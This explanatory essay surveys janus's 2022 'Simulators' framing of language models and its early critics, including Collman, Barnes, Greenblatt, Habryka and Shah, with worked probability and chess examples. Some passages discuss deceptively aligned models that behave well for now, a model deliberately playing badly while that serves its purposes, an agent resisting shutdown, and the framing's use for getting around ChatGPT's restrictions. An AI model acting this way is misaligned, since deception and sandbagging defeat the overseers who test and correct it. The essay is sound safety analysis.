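# Early Critiques of the Simulator Framing of Language Models

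## The simulator framing of September 2022 and its first critics

The simulator framing is a way of thinking about large language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT. An author writing as janus proposed it in *Simulators*, a long essay posted on 2 September 2022 to LessWrong, a forum where the risks of advanced AI are often discussed. janus did the work while at Conjecture, an AI safety company. The essay treats a language model as a rule for continuing a text, and distinguishes that rule from the people, machines and events the text portrays. For example, the same model can write a letter in Napoleon's voice and then a page of a chess manual, but in janus's view it is neither Napoleon nor the manual's author.

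### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given some tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. It learns to do this through next-token prediction, in which developers run the model on text from a large collection, compare its probabilities with the token that actually follows, and adjust the model's internal numbers to give that token a higher probability. Every position in a text serves as an exercise. janus gives the example "The answer is a question", which yields four exercises: "The" should be followed by "answer", "The answer" by "is", and so on.

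The training penalty is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose a text begins "The ship left the" and the next token is "port". A model that gave "port" a probability of 0.7 has a loss of −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, while one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6.

The argument janus makes relies on log loss being a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the lowest average loss when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose the next word in a certain kind of text is "port" 70 percent of the time and "harbor" 30 percent. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives "port" 0.99 and "harbor" 0.01 has an average loss of 1.39. The property holds whatever the data contain, including errors and fiction.

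To generate text, a program draws one token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats. Starting from "The ship left the", it might draw "port", then "at", then "dawn", and it can continue for pages. The resulting text is a rollout, and the opening that the user supplied is the prompt. Because the draws are random, a second run from the same prompt might give "The ship left the harbor without him".

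The probability of a whole rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A model with perfect probabilities at every step would therefore produce texts with the same frequencies as the data. No real model gets there.

The loop never runs during next-token training, because each exercise starts from text in the collection, regardless of the network's previous guess. A model with only this training is a base model. Commercial assistants go through further training stages, including reinforcement learning (RL), which scores a model's own outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. janus wrote mainly about base models and used "GPT" for any transformer (the network design that most language models share) trained on next-token prediction.

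### Why the older categories did not fit

Writers on AI risk developed a vocabulary for advanced AI well before such systems existed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools, and most theory of the period took the goal-directed agent as its central case. janus compared these categories with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and concluded that they described things a base model could be made to do rather than the model itself.

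An agent acts to bring about a goal. janus's example is AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind trained by reinforcement learning. AlphaGo's network can be treated as the Go player itself, but a base model's network is distinct from the characters it produces. The same network can produce several characters with opposed aims in one story, and they disappear when the scene changes. It will continue a story in which a schemer is caught as readily as one in which he succeeds. janus quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who compared GPT-3 soon after its release to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents.

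A possible objection is that the network is still an agent, with the single goal of predicting text or playing roles well. janus discussed a similar remark by the writer Gwern Branwen, while noting that his actual view was subtler. They replied that an agent that valued accurate prediction would be expected to steer toward text that is easy to predict, try to improve itself, and resist being switched off. janus found no reason to expect any of this from GPT, because its output during training does not influence the text it must predict next, so training does not reward steering. This argument rests on incentives, not experiments, and janus concluded only that a role-player behind the roles is an extra hypothesis for which they had not noticed evidence. Some of the essay's footnotes qualify the account of the incentives.

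An oracle gives true answers to questions. Log loss rewards agreement with the training text, whether or not the text is true, so where people usually get a fact wrong, a good predictor of their writing will get it wrong too. A base model may also elaborate on a question instead of answering it, or continue whatever story the question seemed to belong to.

janus thought that researchers who tested base models as if they were oracles had underrated them. In support they collected results in which a change of prompt alone raised the score: a 400 percent increase in accuracy at sorting lists when the prompt took the form of Python code, and up to 30 percent on benchmarks from putting the worked examples in a different order. The figures make a good case that no single prompt measures what a base model can do. They do not favor the word "simulator" over other descriptions on which output depends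 heavily on the prompt.

The remaining categories, which janus discussed more briefly, are the genie, which carries out commands, and the tool, which performs one specific task. OpenAI had already further trained some models to follow instructions (InstructGPT) or write code (Codex), and janus counted these as examples of the genie mode. But instruction-following is a small part of human writing, and a base model is trained on the rest as well.

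The nearest existing term was "behavior cloning", the machine-learning name for reconstructing a skill from records of someone exercising it. janus accepted the term as literally correct but objected that it suggests a single demonstrator, and a ceiling at that demonstrator's ability. Most prompts that yield coherent text never occur in the training data, so the model must be combining what it has learned to produce situations that nobody recorded.

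### The rule and the characters

janus settled on the word "simulator". They tested it by giving a GPT model a list of definitions of the other categories and letting it supply the missing one. The completion, which the essay prints, describes a system optimized only for realism, which might produce agents or oracles along the way. janus added the element of time, which this definition only hints at. A simulation imitates a process as it unfolds, and the sampling loop does this one token at a time.

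Whatever appears in the rollout is a simulacrum. Characters are simulacra, and so is a thunderstorm, or a web page that the text reproduces.

To explain how the network relates to what it simulates, janus compared it to the laws of physics. The same laws govern students who pass an exam and students who fail it, so one student's failure is not evidence of a failing in the laws. In the analogy, the network's probabilities correspond to the laws, the text so far to the state of the world, and adding a token to one step in time. janus also used Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a fixed rule. Patterns called gliders travel across the grid while the rule that produces them stays the same and has no location.

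Distinguishing the network from the characters it simulates helps sort out questions that otherwise seem to have several answers. "Is GPT an agent?" can be asked about the network or about a character in a rollout, and the answers can differ. "GPT got this wrong" becomes a statement about one prompt, because a wrong answer may be the accurate prediction if the prompt sets up a careless pupil.

janus acknowledged a weakness in the analogy. A student's knowledge of the course belongs to the student, not to the laws of physics. The division is less clean in a language model, because the network's weights store many facts and the prompt helps determine which of them appear in the output. janus warned against applying the exam analogy to language models without adjustment and promised a fuller treatment in a later post.

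janus also used physics to explain how a network could learn such a rule from examples. With a record of what followed from every possible starting condition, repeated without limit, a learner could recover the law by counting outcomes. A real collection of text is far too small for that, so the learner must find regularities that compress the data, much as physicists inferred general laws from limited observations. On this account, a better guess at the law is the same thing as a lower prediction loss. They expected rollouts to become harder to distinguish from the training text as the loss falls.

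"Physics" here means the regularities in how text continues, though the word is easily taken to mean more. *Simulator Theory*, LessWrong's topic page on the framing, once described language models as simulating "the mechanics underlying our world". A later wording on LessWrong narrows this to the mechanics of whatever process generated the text, which may be people writing or the things they write about.

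### The prediction orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis, the best-known claim about goals in the older theory, holds that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. janus derived a counterpart for predictors, which they called the prediction orthogonality thesis. It holds that a model whose objective is prediction can portray agents pursuing any goals with any degree of skill, up to a limit set by the model's own power.

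The argument is that if agents with any goal are possible, and agents can in principle be predicted, then a predictor can portray agents with any goal. A model's skill limits how capable an agent it can portray, so a weak model cannot portray a brilliant strategist. A strong model can still portray a fool, just as a clever person can foresee a foolish move.

janus then asked which way training pushes. RL pushes a network toward being better at its goal. Next-token prediction, they argued, pushes in a direction that has no fixed relation to any character's goal, and their reasons concern what the training text is like. People rarely act in the best way for their own ends, so predicting them well means predicting their mistakes. The aims recorded on one page conflict with those on the next. Many tokens, such as the year in a date stamp, are not anyone's step toward anything. And as the port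 and harbor example shows, log loss rewards a model for spreading its probability when the outcome is uncertain, while uncertainty gives an agent that maximizes some quantity no reason to act more randomly. janus concluded that neither the network nor the characters need become better at pursuing goals as the loss goes down.

The thesis concerns what a predictor can portray, but it doesn't specify which characters a particular model will portray or how often. It also doesn't imply that the output is safe. Citing the LessWrong writer Veedrac, janus notes that a model's output can have the same effects as a dangerous agent's actions even if the model doesn't care about the consequences.

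### The limits janus stated

janus made the central claim conditional. GPT is a simulator, they wrote, "insofar as it is inner-aligned". Inner alignment is the condition that a trained network pursues the objective it was trained on and not some other goal. If the condition fails, janus said, many of the properties they described may fail with it, prediction orthogonality among them. Near the end of the essay they listed as open whether predictive models should be expected to form goals of their own, by what mechanism that would come about, and how anyone could test for it. So the claim that gives the essay its title depends on a premise that janus did not claim to have established.

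Another limit is that a prompt leaves open who wrote it and why, and a great many real situations could have led to the same words. janus granted that the text at hand "severely underdetermines" the process that produced the next token, but thought a simulation could still work by filling in details as needed, as human imagination does.

The training data raise a similar difficulty because they cover only some of the conditions a model may later encounter. Several rules may fit the data equally well but produce different outputs on an unfamiliar prompt. janus also left unresolved what happens when every training text comes from one reward-maximizing agent, in which case a simulator and an agent might be hard to tell apart.

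The essay's appendix discusses a borderline case of a simulator, the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. janus mentions a generator of anime pictures that always poses its characters with their hands out of sight, because hands are hard to draw convincingly. The generator can avoid hands because it is scored on pictures it produces itself. A base model in training cannot avoid a difficult token, because the training text determines what comes next. janus imagined a text generator trained adversarially that steered conversations away from topics likely to expose it, and was willing to call it an agent that wants to roleplay accurately. Whether a system is a simulator in the strict sense therefore depends on how it was trained, not only on whether its output is fluent.

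janus wrote from long practice with GPT-3, most of it spent on open-ended rollouts that ran to hundreds of pages. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 30 November 2022, almost three months after the essay. How further training, such as RL from human feedback, would change a simulator's behavior appears in the essay only as a question for later work. Practice of this kind is good evidence for how much a base model's output varies with its prompt. It is much weaker evidence for what goes on inside the network, and several of the objections turn on that.

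### The critics in order of date

- September 2022: Joe Collman, in the comments under *Simulators*, asked what would disqualify a model from being a simulator.
- 31 December 2022: Beth Barnes, in *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, doubted that the framing adds much to the statement that a model predicts the next token.
- 17 February 2023: Ryan Greenblatt, in *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, argued that a model can be very good at prediction and very bad at generating plausible text.
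- April 2023 or later: Oliver Habryka, in a review under janus's essay, disputed that a network makes its predictions by running a simulation internally.

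## September 2022: what could count as evidence against the framing

In the comments under *Simulators*, Joe Collman objected to janus's search for the "true name" of the thing GPT represents. janus wanted a term like "lens", which names something natural selection found without specifying any one lens's diameter or focal length. Collman thought it was a mistake to assume that such a name exists. If "GPT" means a transformer trained on next-token prediction, he wrote, then that is already its true name. He treated the kind of model this training produces as a separate question that has to be answered by examining the models, and the answer could differ from one model to the next even where inner alignment hasn't failed.

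He also saw a risk of "motte-and-baileying", in which a speaker makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when someone objects, and returns to the bold one once the objector has gone. Here the modest claim might be that repeatedly sampling from a predictor produces something that resembles a simulation, and the bold one that the network has every property people associate with simulators.

janus replied that a thing can have several true names because types are hierarchical. GPT-3 is a GPT, a GPT is a simulator, a simulator is a machine-learning model, and so on up. They wanted a word for the whole class so that people could state a fact about all its members at once. Among the members janus listed were recurrent networks, the image generator DALL-E, and n-gram models, which just count how often each word follows the few words before it. The word's silence about internal workings was,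 to janus, a feature. A model approaches being a simulator, in its behavior, to the extent that it minimizes the prediction loss.

They did exclude one kind of model, the deceptively aligned model, which behaves as its developers want for the time being while pursuing some other goal. Such a model might pass for a simulator today, but its behavior doesn't show something very important about it and may change later. janus admitted that nobody had a clear way to distinguish such a model from one that merely generalizes badly, and asked Collman for an example of a GPT that would not be a simulator.

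Collman said he couldn't name evidence against the framing until he knew what it claimed. He granted the hierarchy, though he saw no reason to assume that every GPT belongs in the same category. He asked what "simulator" implies about mechanism, if anything, and what the qualification "up to inner misalignment" rules out. If any model that behaves unlike a simulator can be reclassified as inner-misaligned, no model could be a counterexample. Collman also doubted that a flawed simulator can be neatly distinguished from a pretended one. He argued that output can systematically mislead people without any intent behind it, because selection may have favored things that mislead them.

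His practical worry was that people might take "GPT is a simulator", add that simulators have some property p, and conclude that GPT has p. He thought a weaker argument was justified: it is usually useful to think of GPT models as simulators, and simulators have p, so we should suspect that a given model has p and then try to confirm or falsify it.

For example, janus had argued that language models don't tend to steer toward easily predicted text. Someone reasoning in the way Collman feared would consider this settled. The kind of reasoning he accepted would lead someone to test it by letting the model write at length and checking whether it drifts toward predictable text by more than sampling error would explain, while being prepared to find that it does.

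### How much the claim excludes

Another reader complained that janus had offered no evidence that GPT simulates anything, beyond remarking that the word makes GPT's odd properties seem natural. A commenter called Lauren replied that the essay was "just a reframing of the prediction objective" to describe a model in use, and janus agreed. On this reading, any model trained on log loss and sampled in a loop is a simulator by definition, including an n-gram model of the sort Claude Shannon described in 1951. No experiment on a finished model could therefore count against the claim.

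A much stronger reading is that the network produces each token by running an internal model of the writer or of the world. Researchers could find evidence against this by looking inside networks. But janus said they had not meant to make claims about how the network works internally, so such evidence would not refute what they wrote.

A claim about behavior on unfamiliar prompts falls between these. Collman came close to stating it in a later review thread, this time mostly defending the essay. He now thought that janus claimed almost nothing about mechanism, and that "GPT is a simulator" was meant to apply only if the simulator-like behavior generalizes robustly. He wasn't sure that janus had a more precise criterion. He preferred to say that GPT "currently produces simulations", because "is" suggests we know the model won't stop producing them.

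This version could turn out to be false, because it requires a model to continue a text as the text's likely source would, even on prompts that appear in no training document. It does not specify how the network does this. Most of the useful evidence bears on this version, and the disputes in the review thread make more sense as disputes about it.

### AlphaZero and Magnus Carlsen

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made Collman's complaint more bluntly in that thread. He wrote that if a simulation is only a string of tokens moving forward step by step, then practically every system that is even slightly recurrent is a simulator. His example was AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. To choose a move, it also plays out many possible futures, position by position. Yet it has few of the traits that janus described, so Habryka asked what the label helps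 anyone predict.

Charlie Steiner, another LessWrong writer, replied that the training makes the difference. Given the first twenty moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, AlphaZero will play whatever it rates most likely to win, while a model trained to predict game records should try to continue as Carlsen would. Steiner added that a language model may behave as though it knows a fact under one prompt and not under another, whereas AlphaZero's training works to remove such inconsistencies.

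The appendix to *Simulators* supports Steiner here. janus gave a table of borderline cases, among them SimCity, human imagination and the Game of Life, and compared them on six properties:

- it learns from data without separate labels;
- training pushes it to match the transition probabilities of that data;
- it generates rollouts;
- it is distinct from the things it simulates;
- its outputs are probabilities;
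- it treats its input as partial evidence about a situation, not as a complete description.

GPT has all six. AlphaZero isn't in the table, but it would lack at least two, because it has no body of recorded games to match and its network can be treated as the player itself. Habryka's charge is therefore too broad as he put it. A narrower version is right, because a person can determine most of the six from the training code and the sampling loop without knowing how the model will behave away from its training text.

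Habryka also listed wrong predictions he had seen readers draw from the framing. Some readers said base models could not have situational awareness, by which he meant behavior that becomes sensitive to the context in which the model runs. Some said language models could not become superhuman at various tasks because they only simulate human thinking. He noted that the models had since become superhuman at some of those tasks. Others said developers could scale current designs as far as they liked and get nothing worse than more faithful simulations.

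He thought the essay itself made these predictions, though he wasn't certain, and they are hard to find there. janus had rejected the idea that a model's ability is capped at that of its demonstrators. In a footnote, janus allowed that a simulated character might try to influence its own prompt "if they knew what was happening", which leaves open the possibility of a kind of awareness. On scaling, janus warned that underestimating a model becomes more dangerous as its untested abilities grow. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who thought the essay broadly correct, agreed that many readers, perhaps most, had taken it too far.

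Habryka didn't name the people he had in mind, so his list doesn't show how common the errors were. But the errors have the form Collman had described. Each starts from "it is a simulator" and adds something that simulators supposedly can't do, without testing the claim.

### Shah's rule for forecasting a base model

Shah answered the charge that the framing was empty with a rule for forecasting how a base model will continue a text. The forecaster works out which real-world process most probably produced the text so far, then predicts what that process would write next. If a prompt looks like a hurried pupil's homework, the forecast is a hurried pupil's next line, mistakes included.

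He immediately said that the rule is false if taken literally, though he thought it was a good first approximation. For example, a model won't factor enormous numbers just because the prompt looks like the work of a program that can.

Habryka objected that the rule only describes the training task. He compared it to telling people to predict AlphaZero by picking some promising moves, playing each one out, and choosing the one that wins most often, which he called approximately useless. The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because few people can tell which chess move wins most often, but nearly everyone has had years of practice at guessing what a pupil, a lawyer or an angry customer will write next. A rule that restates the training objective can still help if people are already good at the task. It can also turn out to be wrong, because a network may not do well at what it was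 trained to do.

Habryka had a better counterexample. Language models have broader knowledge than any living person, so no real-world process except a language model fits the text they write. Shah answered that he meant the rule only for base models, not for models with further training. He said it is hard to get a base model to combine knowledge that no single person tends to have. His example was a rap about the benefits of blood donation that also reasons carefully about the evidence. It often works to write a prompt that makes the text look like the work of a rare author who could do both. Someone could check this prediction by asking for the same combination with and without such an author in the prompt.

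The rule's first step, working out who is writing, has had some testing. One post collected in *All of janus's Comments + Replies* describes a small trial with gpt-4-base, the base model behind GPT-4. janus gave the model comments by Gwern Branwen and by Beth Barnes and looked at the probability it assigned to each as the author, which was about 92 percent for Gwern and about 6 percent for Barnes. Even 6 percent is high when the prompt offers no list of names to choose from. The prompt also did not mention LessWrong, although the comments' content revealed the setting.

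Jacob Pfau replied to janus that Gwern was an easy case, with more than 11,000 comments on the site. About a year earlier, Pfau had run a broader test on GPT-3. He collected new tweets from random accounts with over 10,000 followers and asked the model who wrote them. The true author was among its top three guesses more than 10 percent of the time. After a rough correction for tweets that mention the author's own name or organization, he put the accuracy at about 10 percent, which he still regarded as a strong sign that the model could identify authors.

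Two comments and a benchmark recalled from memory are weak evidence, but they suggest that base models infer a good deal about an author from a short text. They don't address whether a model then continues the text as that author would, which is the other half of Shah's rule.

### The reversal curse

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thought that the reversal curse, a known failure of language models, already counted heavily against the framing. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" may not learn "B is A". For example, if the training text says only that Ada Finch is the composer of *Northern Lights* (both invented here), the model may complete "Ada Finch is the composer of" correctly and still fail at "The composer of *Northern Lights* is".

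Turner reasoned that if inner beings controlled most of the output, they would presumably be smart enough to remember the fact the other way round. A commenter who agreed with much of Turner's criticism didn't see how the finding was much evidence either way about an inner being that decides what to simulate. Others objected that janus had never proposed such a being. Someone else noted that people show the same asymmetry, since it's easier to recall what a foreign word means than to produce the word from its meaning.

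The replies are right about the inner being, since janus had also rejected that idea. But the reversal curse is relevant to the behavioral claim. A musicologist who can say what Finch composed can usually say who composed *Northern Lights*. A model that portrays her answering the first question but failing the second is portraying her poorly, whatever happens inside the network.

Reaching the lowest log loss on a large enough collection of text would require a model to answer in both directions, because people ask both questions. But training rewards only the order that occurs in the text, and a real network may never learn to infer one direction from the other. The reversal curse is evidence against the claim that present models already portray knowledgeable people faithfully, but not against the claim that they come closer as the loss falls. It would count against that second claim only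 if the failure persisted while the loss on such sentences kept improving.

### Chess as a test

Janus's prediction orthogonality thesis caps the skill a model can portray at the model's own power, so a defender can blame any bad result in a test of this kind on lack of power. Getting a better result from the same model under a different prompt would rule out that explanation. If a model can play well but plays badly when the prompt calls for a bad player, lack of power isn't the reason.

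Chess suits the purpose because skill has a number. Game records often list the players' ratings above the moves, so a prompt can specify a weak or a strong player and leave everything else alone. Under the Elo system, a player rated R who meets an opponent rated S has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A player rated 1200 who meets an opponent rated 1800 can expect about 3 points from 100 games.

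Now imagine three models that play 100 games each against an opponent rated 1800, with different ratings in the prompt. Suppose that two of them can play as well as a 2000-rated player when they play their best. One of the two continues the game as a player of the stated rating would, so far as it is able, and the other always tries to win. The third has learned what an average club game looks like, at about 1500, and ignores the rating. The formula gives these expected scores:

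| Model | Prompt says 1200 | Prompt says 1800 | Prompt says 2400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues as the stated player would | 3 | 50 | 76 |
| Always tries to win | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Ignores the rating | 15 | 15 | 15 |

When the prompt gives a rating of 2400, the predictor and the win-maximizer score the same because both have reached the limit of their ability. They differ when the prompt indicates a weak player, so a researcher who tested only strong play, as benchmarks usually do, could not tell which kind of model it was. The test also works without ratings. If the prompt consists of twenty careless moves, a good predictor should infer a careless player and keep blundering, while a win-maximizer should play its best from that position.

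A single game can't show whether GPT-3 is portraying a muddled player or has lost track of the board. One reader of the essay gave it the opening moves 1.e4 c5 2.d4 cxd4 and got back a game that ran to move 37. The reader admired the moves at first, then noticed that they were no longer legal toward the end. In fact, there is an illegal move as early as Black's thirteenth, which puts the queen on a square that Black's own bishop has occupied since the start of the game. Only a second prompt that got better play out of the same model could help to decide between the two explanations.

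The way the program picks moves also matters. Suppose that in one position weak players find the best move 40 percent of the time and otherwise make one of six mistakes, each 10 percent of the time. If the program draws its moves in proportion to the probabilities of a model that predicts these players perfectly, it will also find the best move 40 percent of the time. If it always takes the most probable move instead, it will find the best move every time. Over many positions, this could make a model stronger than any of the players it learned from, even if no part of the system wants to win. The gain depends on the players' mistakes being spread across different moves. If 60 percent of them make the same mistake, a program that always takes the most probable move will make it every time.

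So a model that outplays the players it learned from isn't, by itself, a counterexample to the framing. A serious counterexample, at least for chess, would be a model that plays at full strength under a 1200 prompt when its moves are sampled in proportion to its probabilities. But this test can't rule out a deceptively aligned model of the kind janus excluded, which might play badly when prompted to for as long as that served its purposes. Its scores would look like those in the top row of the table.

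### The Decision Transformer correction

janus had their own example of a predictor that exceeds its teachers, and it turned out to be wrong. It was the Decision Transformer, which treats reinforcement learning as sequence prediction. It learns from records of past attempts at a task, each labeled with the reward that followed, and a user then asks it for the actions that go with a high reward. *Simulators* called it "a supreme counterexample" to the supposed ceiling, on the grounds that it matched the best results in its field after training on random actions.

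A commenter who had run such experiments said this was not true. The original Decision Transformer paper used random data only in a toy example. In the commenter's own tests on a standard set of simulated movement tasks, a Decision Transformer trained on random data reached only 4 percent of the performance it reached with access to expert data. The commenter also corrected janus's claim that a version of the system trained on many Atari games matched the best results on them. In the paper janus cited, a reinforcement learning method trained on a single game did better. janus thanked the commenter and promised to correct the post.

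The general point may still hold, since the chess example shows one way a predictor can outperform its demonstrators. But this only works if the demonstrators are right more often than they make any particular mistake, and random actions don't meet that condition. The 4 percent figure shows how far a predictor can fall short when good play is scarce in its data, even if the user asks for its best play.

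## December 2022: whether "simulator" adds anything to "predictor"

On 31 December 2022 Beth Barnes, who went on to found the AI testing organization METR, published a short list of mistakes that she thought the simulator framing encouraged. She described the post as rough and said she was probably being very uncharitable. She wasn't confident that anyone held the views she listed or that janus's essay was to blame for them.

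Her general complaint was that "simulator" adds little to a plainer description, in which the model predicts what would come next if the text so far had appeared in its training data. She wanted people to think about exactly what those data contain, but thought the framing drew their attention to accurate simulation of the world. In her examples, she doubted that current models work by simulating physics or that long rollouts stay accurate, and she suspected that a model might absorb an agent it was portraying. The example closest to her general complaint concerns models that describe documents they were never given.

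### What a predictor already determines

Barnes is clearly right in one sense. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole rollout, or of any continuation of a prompt, is the product of the predicted probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A complete set of next-token predictions therefore determines the probability of every continuation, and so the probability of anything that could happen in one.

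Suppose a prompt leaves a thief outside a guarded room. The story continues with "The guard slept" with probability 0.6 and "The guard woke" with probability 0.4. If the thief escapes in 90 percent of the continuations where the guard sleeps and 20 percent of those where the guard wakes, the probability of an escape is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.62, and calculating it doesn't require generating a story.

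The derivation also works in reverse. Dividing the probability that a text begins "The guard slept" by the probability that it begins "The guard" gives the predicted probability that the next word is "slept". So a predictor of text and a simulator of text, in janus's sense, contain the same information. The predictor leaves open only whether the program draws its tokens at random or always takes the most probable one.

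However, the same information can be much easier to use in one form than in another. GPT-3 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, so a prompt has around 10^470 possible continuations of 100 tokens, and nobody can add up the probabilities of all those in which the thief escapes. But a person can generate a thousand stories and count the escapes. If the true probability is 0.62, the share of stories with an escape will usually be within about three percentage points of it. Engineers also call this kind of estimate a simulation, and its usefulness is a fair reason to want a word that draws attention to the sampling loop.

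The analogy with physics, which treats the text so far as the state of the world, is harder to defend on these grounds. A commenter relied on it under Greenblatt's post, and Greenblatt replied that this has no interesting structure. In the Game of Life, the next grid depends only on the present grid, so an observer can ignore all earlier grids. This is the Markov property, and it makes such systems easier to study. A language model's "present state" is the whole text so far, or as much of it as the model can take in, so there is no earlier history to ignore. Any random process has the Markov property if its present state is defined to include its entire past.

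The commenter mostly agreed and said the interesting structure has to come from the texts the model learned from. They also admitted simulacra don't exist purely in the text. They had relied on features that a reader infers from the words, such as who is speaking and what that person wants, to speak of a character.

### One prediction, two possible authors

The uncertainty about who is speaking can be worked out exactly in a small case. Suppose a model is continuing an interview that doesn't name the person answering. The text so far makes author A 90 percent likely and author B 10 percent. A would answer the next question "yes" with probability 0.8, and B with probability 0.1. The best prediction weights each author by how likely they are:

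P("yes") = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

Neither author says yes 73 percent of the time. The number describes the model's uncertainty about two people and matches the behavior of neither.

Now the program draws a token and gets "yes". By Bayes's rule, the probability of author A becomes

P(A | "yes") = (0.9 × 0.8) / 0.73 ≈ 0.986

The program has learned nothing about the real interview. Its own random draw has become part of the evidence. If it had drawn "no" instead, the probability of A would have dropped to 0.18 / 0.27, or about 0.667. If the interview continues with similar questions, which each author answers independently at the same rate, the predictions develop like this:

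| Answers so far | Probability of author A | Probability that the next answer is "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.730 |
| Yes | 0.986 | 0.790 |
| No | 0.667 | 0.567 |
| No, no | 0.308 | 0.315 |

After two answers of "no", B is the more likely author, although the odds were nine to one against B at the start. A reader who started at that point might say the model "is simulating B", but this leaves out the 31 percent chance that it will continue as A.

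In *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, Greenblatt objected that people describe a model as simulating a character, when its output reflects a distribution over everyone who might have written the text. His example was a prompt in the form of a news report that John McCain had been seen tending bar at a seedy nightclub. From a few quick samples, he estimated that OpenAI's code-davinci-002 assigned about a 90 percent probability to the text being from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. Many more tokens might make the newspaper certain but leave the writer and publication date uncertain. Greenblatt doubted that the network represents a separate probability for every possible author, though he expected larger models to have some estimate for prolific writers with distinctive styles.

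A commenter answered that they had always taken "simulating" to mean simulating a distribution over possible worlds, which narrows as the text supplies more information. Greenblatt agreed that this was the correct reading of janus's essay, but he objected that it doesn't match what people ordinarily mean by a simulation, and apologized for being pedantic. He also thought the essay had probably improved the thinking of LessWrong readers on average.

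The narrowing happens only on average. In the example, the program draws "no" 27 percent of the time, and the model's estimate of the author then becomes less certain.

Looking at finished rollouts can't settle the matter. A program could secretly pick A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1 at the start, then write the whole interview as that person. It would produce two answers of "yes" with probability 0.9 × 0.8² + 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.577. The model that never picks an author produces them with probability 0.73 × 0.790, which is also 0.577. The two probabilities match for every other sequence of answers as well.

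The two give different results when someone goes back to the middle of a rollout and generates the rest again. Suppose the first answer was "no". If the program had committed to an author, every new attempt at the second answer would come from that author, so it would be "yes" either 80 percent of the time or 10 percent, depending on the author. Without a commitment, it would be "yes" about 57 percent of the time.

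Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a test of this kind based on the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits all its replies. If the person regenerates that answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, which couldn't happen if it had settled on one at the start. They add that a chatbot could easily avoid this by writing its choice in a hidden monologue. They give no counts, so the example shows that a chatbot can play without settling on an object, but not how often this happens.

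### Guessing the character and guessing the document

If the two descriptions contain the same information, they can differ only in what people infer from them. Barnes gave an example in which the inference goes wrong. A prompt contains an introduction to a blog post about language models and the post's title, but not the post itself, followed by a question about the post's account of the field's history. The model replies with a confident summary. Barnes called this "offscreen text hallucination", because the summary implies that the prompt contains text that isn't there.

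Her explanation was that the training data include many documents with pieces missing. A web page may have had its article in an image, or the software that prepared the data may have removed the article but kept the discussion of it. In such documents people go on to discuss a text that the model can't see, so a good predictor should do the same.

She had heard an enthusiast for the simulator framing argue that no training could teach a model to tell whether it was reading a text or making one up, roughly because it is simulating someone browsing the web in both cases. She disagreed. A network does quite different things when it copies a quotation from earlier in the prompt and when it makes one up, so she would be surprised if there were no way to tell the cases apart. She expected this kind of hallucination to be easier to fix than some others. The enthusiast had inferred a limit on the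 network from a description of the simulated scene, but that description doesn't imply one.

A later LessWrong post, *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating*, praises janus's essay for breaking old assumptions but agrees with Barnes on this point. It cites model-written reviews of films that don't exist, attributed to characters known for telling the truth. Someone who takes the simulator view literally would expect an honest character to admit they hadn't heard of the film, but the model writes the review anyway. This is unsurprising if the model is predicting documents, since a text headed as a film review nearly always reviews the film.

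A defender of the framing can reasonably reply that the thing to simulate is the review's likely author, not the honest character. A film review by a fictional character is most likely a pastiche, and the person writing it would invent the details. This gives the right forecast, but the defender reaches it by asking what sort of document the prompt resembles and who writes such documents, which is the question Barnes wanted people to ask. The word "simulator" tends to make people ask what the character would do. That is often a good shortcut, but it fails when the character and the person writing the character would do different things.

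### Why some readers wanted to keep the word

A commenter on Barnes's post thought its main value was in correcting two worse pictures. One, common among AI safety theorists, was of GPT-3 as a rational agent with its own goals. The other, which the commenter often met among academics, was that language models are "just" stochastic parrots, which string words together without understanding them. The commenter suspected that this view came from experience with n-gram models and other early systems, which do lack understanding. The simulator framing gives a reason why a system trained only to predict the next token could end up with a complicated model of the world.

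They also argued that the simulator framing, unlike "next-token prediction", conveys that the training text comes from many different people. Unlike a program that clones a single expert, a model trained on the text of millions of writers should behave differently depending on which of them the context suggests.

This is true, but it is a fact about the training data, which Barnes's description explicitly mentions. Anyone who thinks about what the data contains will notice that it has many authors. The commenter came close to granting this when they guessed that experience had given Barnes a much more sophisticated picture of language models than most people have, so the framing looked to her like a simplification. If that guess is right, how much "simulator" adds depends on what the reader already knows.

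Steiner, who had defended the framing against Habryka's AlphaZero example, conceded that it is no more accurate than thinking directly about next-token prediction. He thought its advantage was compression, because the word "simulacrum" replaces "a character that appears in text sampled from a model", and this can make longer thoughts possible. He considered the framing definitely useful for prompting base models and probably useful for finding ways around ChatGPT's restrictions.

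A defender in the same thread acknowledged that talk of simulacra directs people's attention to humanlike characters and may keep them from noticing more general ways to get the text they want. For example, someone who wants a model to sort a list might invent a meticulous librarian when a few lines of Python code would work better.

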